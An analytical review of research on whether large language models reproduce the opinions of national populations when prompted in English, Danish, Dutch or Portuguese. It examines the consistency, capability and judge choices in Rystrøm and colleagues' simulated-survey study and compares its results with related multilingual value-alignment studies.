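More capable models often seem to answer more consistently. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger models cope better with rewording, though all remain sensitive to it. But this doesn't always hold. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o's noise ratio exceeded 1 on six of ten questions, while the small Qwen2.5-3B's answers barely changed with tone. In the preprint's Portuguese results, gpt-4-turbo was much better aligned than gpt-3.5-turbo, but the newer GPT-4o was back at roughly gpt-3.5-turbo's level. Rystrøm and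 colleagues note that self-consistency showed roughly the same pattern.

### Is inconsistency an error or a property of the model?

Both views can be correct, depending on what the score is for. A researcher who wants to know how a model portrays Denmark on average can treat variation between prompts as measurement error and average it out. But someone who asks only once gets a single answer, and that answer includes the noise.

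Suppose 50% of a population supports a policy. One model always estimates 60%, and another estimates 40% half the time and 60% the other half. Every answer from either model is wrong by ten points, but the second model's average is right. The workshop paper makes the related argument that inconsistency can be as harmful as bias, drawing on *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

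Some of the variation may be meaningful. Kamal and colleagues suggest a model may treat wording as evidence about how it should respond. Wright and colleagues found the same justifications recurring across prompts even where the models took different positions, which would be odd if the answers were purely random. The uncorrected alignment of single answers is therefore worth reporting for users, alongside an estimate with the noise removed.

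### Are newer models steadier?

On some tasks they are much steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a smaller certain payment, and looked for the payment at which each model was indifferent. Across fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, answers generally varied less in later generations and larger models. Among current models, the standard deviation over repeated runs was at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, compared with 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (The text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but higher numbers on this measure mean less stability.)

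Their explanation is that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. Whether divorce is justifiable can't be calculated this way. In more realistic scenarios, answers remained unstable when the prompt didn't make clear whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint. These results are therefore only weak evidence that newer models would be more consistent in Rystrøm's test.

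The effect of prompt wording also depends on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that wording moderately affected the values models reported, but hardly affected their choices in tasks where they had to act on a given value. A simulated survey doesn't closely resemble either task.

Even a perfectly consistent model could be badly aligned. Libovický examined how answers to different questions correlate, such as views on religion and on working mothers. In one setup, Mistral's average answers were about as close to American ones as those of another Western country. But its answers correlated with each other much more strongly than people's do, and the pattern of correlations differed more from the American pattern than any other human population's did in the comparison.

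## Does answering in a language bring the values of its speakers?

Rystrøm's test uses language as a proxy for culture. If a model has learned to answer Danish questions as Danes would, its imaginary citizens should have Danish opinions. But the model may form much the same answer whatever the language of the question, and then write it in that language.

Rystrøm and colleagues chose their four languages partly to find out where a model's values come from. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, a small share of which is Danish or Dutch. In post-training, which is mostly in English, developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so if values come from pre-training, answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion. If values come from post-training, the answers should be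 closer to American opinion.

A model's answers in Portuguese could match Brazilian opinion, Portuguese opinion, a blend of the two, or neither. Its answers in English show whether it matches American opinion more closely than that of other English speakers, such as Kenyans or the British.

The inference about training is weaker than it looks. Danish text includes translations of American material, so pre-training could also teach American values in Danish. Post-training could push a model towards tolerant positions that happen to be more common in Denmark than in the United States. Running the same prompts on one model at several stages of training would be a more direct test. This should be possible with OLMo 2, because its developer publishes versions from each of several stages.

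### The models and their benchmarks

The preprint and the workshop paper together cover nine models, all now old. The preprint covers three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-4o. The workshop paper adds three OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Gemma and OLMo represent improvement through size, while the OpenAI models also differ in post-training and cost. The Gemma models differ in training method too. Rystrøm and colleagues note in the preprint that Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27-billion-parameter version in the standard way.

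In the preprint, multilingual capability is a model's average benchmark score in a language, but the benchmarks differ between languages. The English ones cover general knowledge, reading, school mathematics and programming. The Danish ones cover recognising names, judging grammar, answering questions and understanding idioms, and the Portuguese ones include the Brazilian bar exam. A model can raise its English score by getting better at Python, which has no obvious connection to Americans' views on social questions such as divorce.

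### Do more capable models align better?

For Gemma they do, in all four languages. The workshop paper's regression, which holds self-consistency fixed, gives mixed results for the other two families. More capable OLMo models are better aligned in Danish (a coefficient of 0.44) and Dutch (0.29), but there is no significant relationship in English or Portuguese. For OpenAI's models, the relationship is insignificant in Danish and Dutch and negative in English (−0.24) and Portuguese (−0.30). (One figure caption in the workshop paper suggests that English is the exception for OpenAI and OLMo, which contradicts these coefficients.)

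The negative effects are small. If capability runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of −0.30 means that predicted alignment is 0.03 lower for a model scoring ten percentage points higher on the benchmarks. The best alignment scores are around 0.7, so this is stronger evidence that capability doesn't reliably improve alignment than that it reduces it.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest there may be a capability threshold. Below it, better models produce more sensible simulated surveys because they follow instructions better. Above it, other factors dominate, such as the preferences of developers and annotators. This would explain why the smaller open models gain more than OpenAI's.

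The benchmark scores in the preprint make this explanation hard to test, because every OpenAI model averages higher than every Gemma model in both Danish and Portuguese. On the four Danish benchmarks, the Gemma models average about 30%, 61% and 66%, and the OpenAI models 67%, 74% and 74%. In Portuguese, Gemma's averages run from 37% to 64% and OpenAI's from 72% to 87%. A threshold at about 66% in Danish would fit the results, but so would any other relevant difference between Google's models and OpenAI's.

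A threshold would also make the relationship level off, not turn negative. The preferences of developers and annotators could lower alignment, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

Each coefficient is also estimated from only three models. In Danish, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-4o have almost identical benchmark averages, so the OpenAI coefficient there mostly compares gpt-3.5-turbo with the other two. Repeated measurements make each model's score more precise but don't add models. The regression gives each model a single intercept for all languages, so if gpt-4o scored poorly in Portuguese for reasons unrelated to capability, repeated measurements could make an accidental pattern look statistically convincing.

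In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues proposed using Qwen2.5, a model family with a wider range of sizes. Its models run from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, so some might fall on each side of a threshold.

### The results changed between versions

The coefficients below relate capability to alignment, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. US-centric bias means a model agrees more with American opinion than with opinion in the countries where the prompt's language is native.

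| Result | Preprint, six models | Workshop paper, nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI coefficient, English | 0.11* | −0.24* |
| OpenAI coefficient, Portuguese | 0.089 | −0.30* |
| OpenAI coefficient, Danish | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| OpenAI coefficient, Dutch | −0.19* | 0.049 |
| Gemma coefficients | Positive in all four languages* | Positive in all four languages* |
| Models with US-centric bias, English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
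| Models with US-centric bias, Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Models with US-centric bias, Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Models with US-centric bias, Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Highest alignment score | About 0.4 | About 0.7 |

Neither of OpenAI's significant coefficients in the preprint survived. The English one changed sign and the Dutch one disappeared.

The reversal in US-centric bias is larger. Six models appear in both versions, which gives 24 combinations of model and language. The result changed for all six models in Portuguese, five in Dutch and at least two in Danish, or at least 13 of the 24 combinations. Dutch looked like one of the most Americanised languages in the preprint and Portuguese the least, but their positions are swapped in the workshop paper.

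Between the versions, Rystrøm and colleagues replaced gpt-3.5-turbo as the LLM judge and gave the new judge sample statements for and against each topic. They described new rules for selecting and coding the survey questions. They also added OLMo and changed how they calculate and control for self-consistency.

Two of these changes can't explain the reversal in US-centric bias. The regression for that bias estimates it separately for each model in each language, so adding OLMo shouldn't reverse the estimates for the other models. It also has no consistency term. The remaining possible causes are the judge, the survey questions and anything the authors haven't described, and they don't identify the cause in either version. The range of valid responses per model and language is the same in both versions, so the authors may have rescored the same responses, though they don't say so.

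The workshop paper's results deserve more trust because its judge was checked against human labels. But the reversal suggests that another reasonable choice of judge or questions could change the results again.

### Does uniform training data reduce US-centric bias?

Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the workshop results to how uniform the training data is in each language. Most Danish text comes from one country, so a model can learn a clear link between the language and Danish opinion. English and Portuguese text comes from several countries, so the link between each language and any one country's opinion is less clear.

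This fits the pattern in the workshop paper, though not the one in the preprint. The explanation is also incomplete, because a mixture of text from Brazil and Portugal should produce a mixture of the two countries' opinions, and it isn't clear why that would resemble American opinion. Perhaps mixed text leaves more room for defaults learned from English. But Portuguese-language text may be fairly uniform too, since Brazil is so much larger than Portugal.

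For English, part of the apparent bias towards the United States may come from which countries count as "local". Rystrøm and colleagues compare a model's agreement with the United States to its average agreement with a varied group of other English-speaking countries. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.60 with the United States, 0.65 with Canada, 0.62 with Britain, 0.35 with Kenya and 0.33 with Nigeria. The average for the other four is about 0.49, so the model counts as biased towards the United States even though it is closer to Canada and Britain.

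Something like this seems to have happened in the preprint. All six models showed US-centric bias in English, but Rystrøm and colleagues report in an appendix that the Gemma models aligned most closely with Canada's population.

The Danish and Dutch results have a different rival explanation, which is that models may be close to Danish and Dutch opinion whatever language they answer in. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found evidence of this for Dutch opinion. They gave survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, and the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Prompting moved the models somewhat towards the values of other countries but didn't overcome this lean. The study didn't include Denmark, but Danish opinion may be close enough to Dutch opinion for the same to apply.

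Comparing a model's answers across prompt languages would separate the two explanations. Suppose its answers in Danish correlate at 0.62 with Danish opinion and 0.56 with American opinion, so it shows no US-centric bias. If its answers in English correlate at 0.60 with Danish opinion and 0.55 with American opinion, it was already 0.05 closer to Denmark, and switching to Danish added only 0.01. If its English answers instead correlate at 0.50 and 0.60, the language did matter, because switching to Danish turned a lead of 0.10 for the United States into a lead of 0.06 for Denmark.

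Rystrøm and colleagues already have model answers in all four languages and survey scores for every country, so they could make this comparison without rerunning the models. They would need to allow for noisier answers outside English, because that noise shrinks the gap between two correlations.

They suggest testing other languages spoken in several countries, such as Spanish and Swahili, and others spoken mainly in one, such as Japanese. Japanese would be a poor choice because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models were already culturally close to Japan. Turkish would be better because it is also spoken mainly in one country, and Turkey wasn't among the four countries the models favoured.

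### What other studies found when they changed the language

Earlier results were mixed. The workshop paper cites a 2023 paper by Havaldar and colleagues as showing that models struggle to represent emotions in languages other than English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report in an earlier version of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) that Cao and colleagues generally found better alignment when they prompted ChatGPT in a culture's own language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no consistent improvement from switching between English and Arabic.

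The same review covers a study by Anthropic, apparently Durmus and colleagues' 2023 paper. The researchers compared a model's answers with international survey data, using plain English prompts, English prompts that named a country's perspective, and prompts in Russian, Turkish or Chinese. With plain English prompts, the answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Naming a country's perspective could improve the match but risked stereotyping. Translating the prompt didn't consistently improve it.

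Rigouts Terryn and Bulté reached much the same conclusion with a larger experiment. They used 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's survey and 39 from the WVS, and repeated each experiment 12 times, which gave 332,640 responses. Telling a model to answer as, say, a Turkish person improved alignment more than asking in Turkish. Doing both was no better than giving that instruction in English.

If models stored each country's values mainly with its language, asking in Turkish should add something even when the prompt already names Turkey. The result suggests that much of what these models can reproduce about a culture is available in English, perhaps as an outsider's description. Some answers support this, such as Gemini's when asked to describe an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective. It described organising bike tours past windmills and cheese factories.

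They also give an example of how translation can change a question. The English WVS asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable, while the German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners and the Arabic one to sex outside marriage. Casual sex is also one of the topics in Rystrøm's preprint. Rystrøm and colleagues translated their prompts from English instead of using the survey's own translations, so a model may not be answering quite the same question as the people it is compared with.

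However, the simulated survey avoids one problem that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté encountered. When their prompts specified no perspective, models sometimes answered as people and sometimes as machines. GPT-4 rated leisure time either "very important" or "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need any. Asking for ten citizens' views makes clear that the answers should be human.

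Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more countries with a single model, gpt-4o-mini. They used questions from the WVS and the European Values Study about whether various actions are justifiable, and asked each one ten times in every language used for the survey in a given country. They then averaged the answers, weighting each language by its share of that country's questionnaires. The answers varied with language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

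The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost equally in every language. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and similar issues, its answers clustered in the range typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, so its errors were larger for other countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers do.

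Ten of the 32 topics in the preprint's table concern the same actions, which is another reason to split Rystrøm's score by topic. Separate scores would show whether Danish prompts help on the issues where Danes and Americans disagree.

The nationality of a model's developer doesn't seem to explain the lean towards Western opinion. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models align better with the United States than with China, wherever they were developed. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found remarkably similar patterns in American, European and Chinese models. This is some evidence against the idea that the preferences of American developers and annotators are the main cause, though developers elsewhere may use similar data and methods.

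*MSQA* (2026) tests 21 models on 1,064 questions drawn from native sources in 11 language groups, and finds that strong multilingual performance can hide much weaker knowledge of local culture. Models were often confident about unfamiliar topics, and letting them look up information gave only limited and uneven improvements. The questions are factual, so the results don't show which values a model would express.

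Language still changes how some newer models behave. *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan's summary of a July 2026 Anthropic study, reports that Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, and is most candid about its limitations in Dutch. Anthropic's researchers suggest that uneven training data could be the cause, and say they aren't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. These differences are mostly in how Claude treats the user, and a model could be warmer in Arabic and still hold views on religion or divorce far from those of most Arabic speakers.
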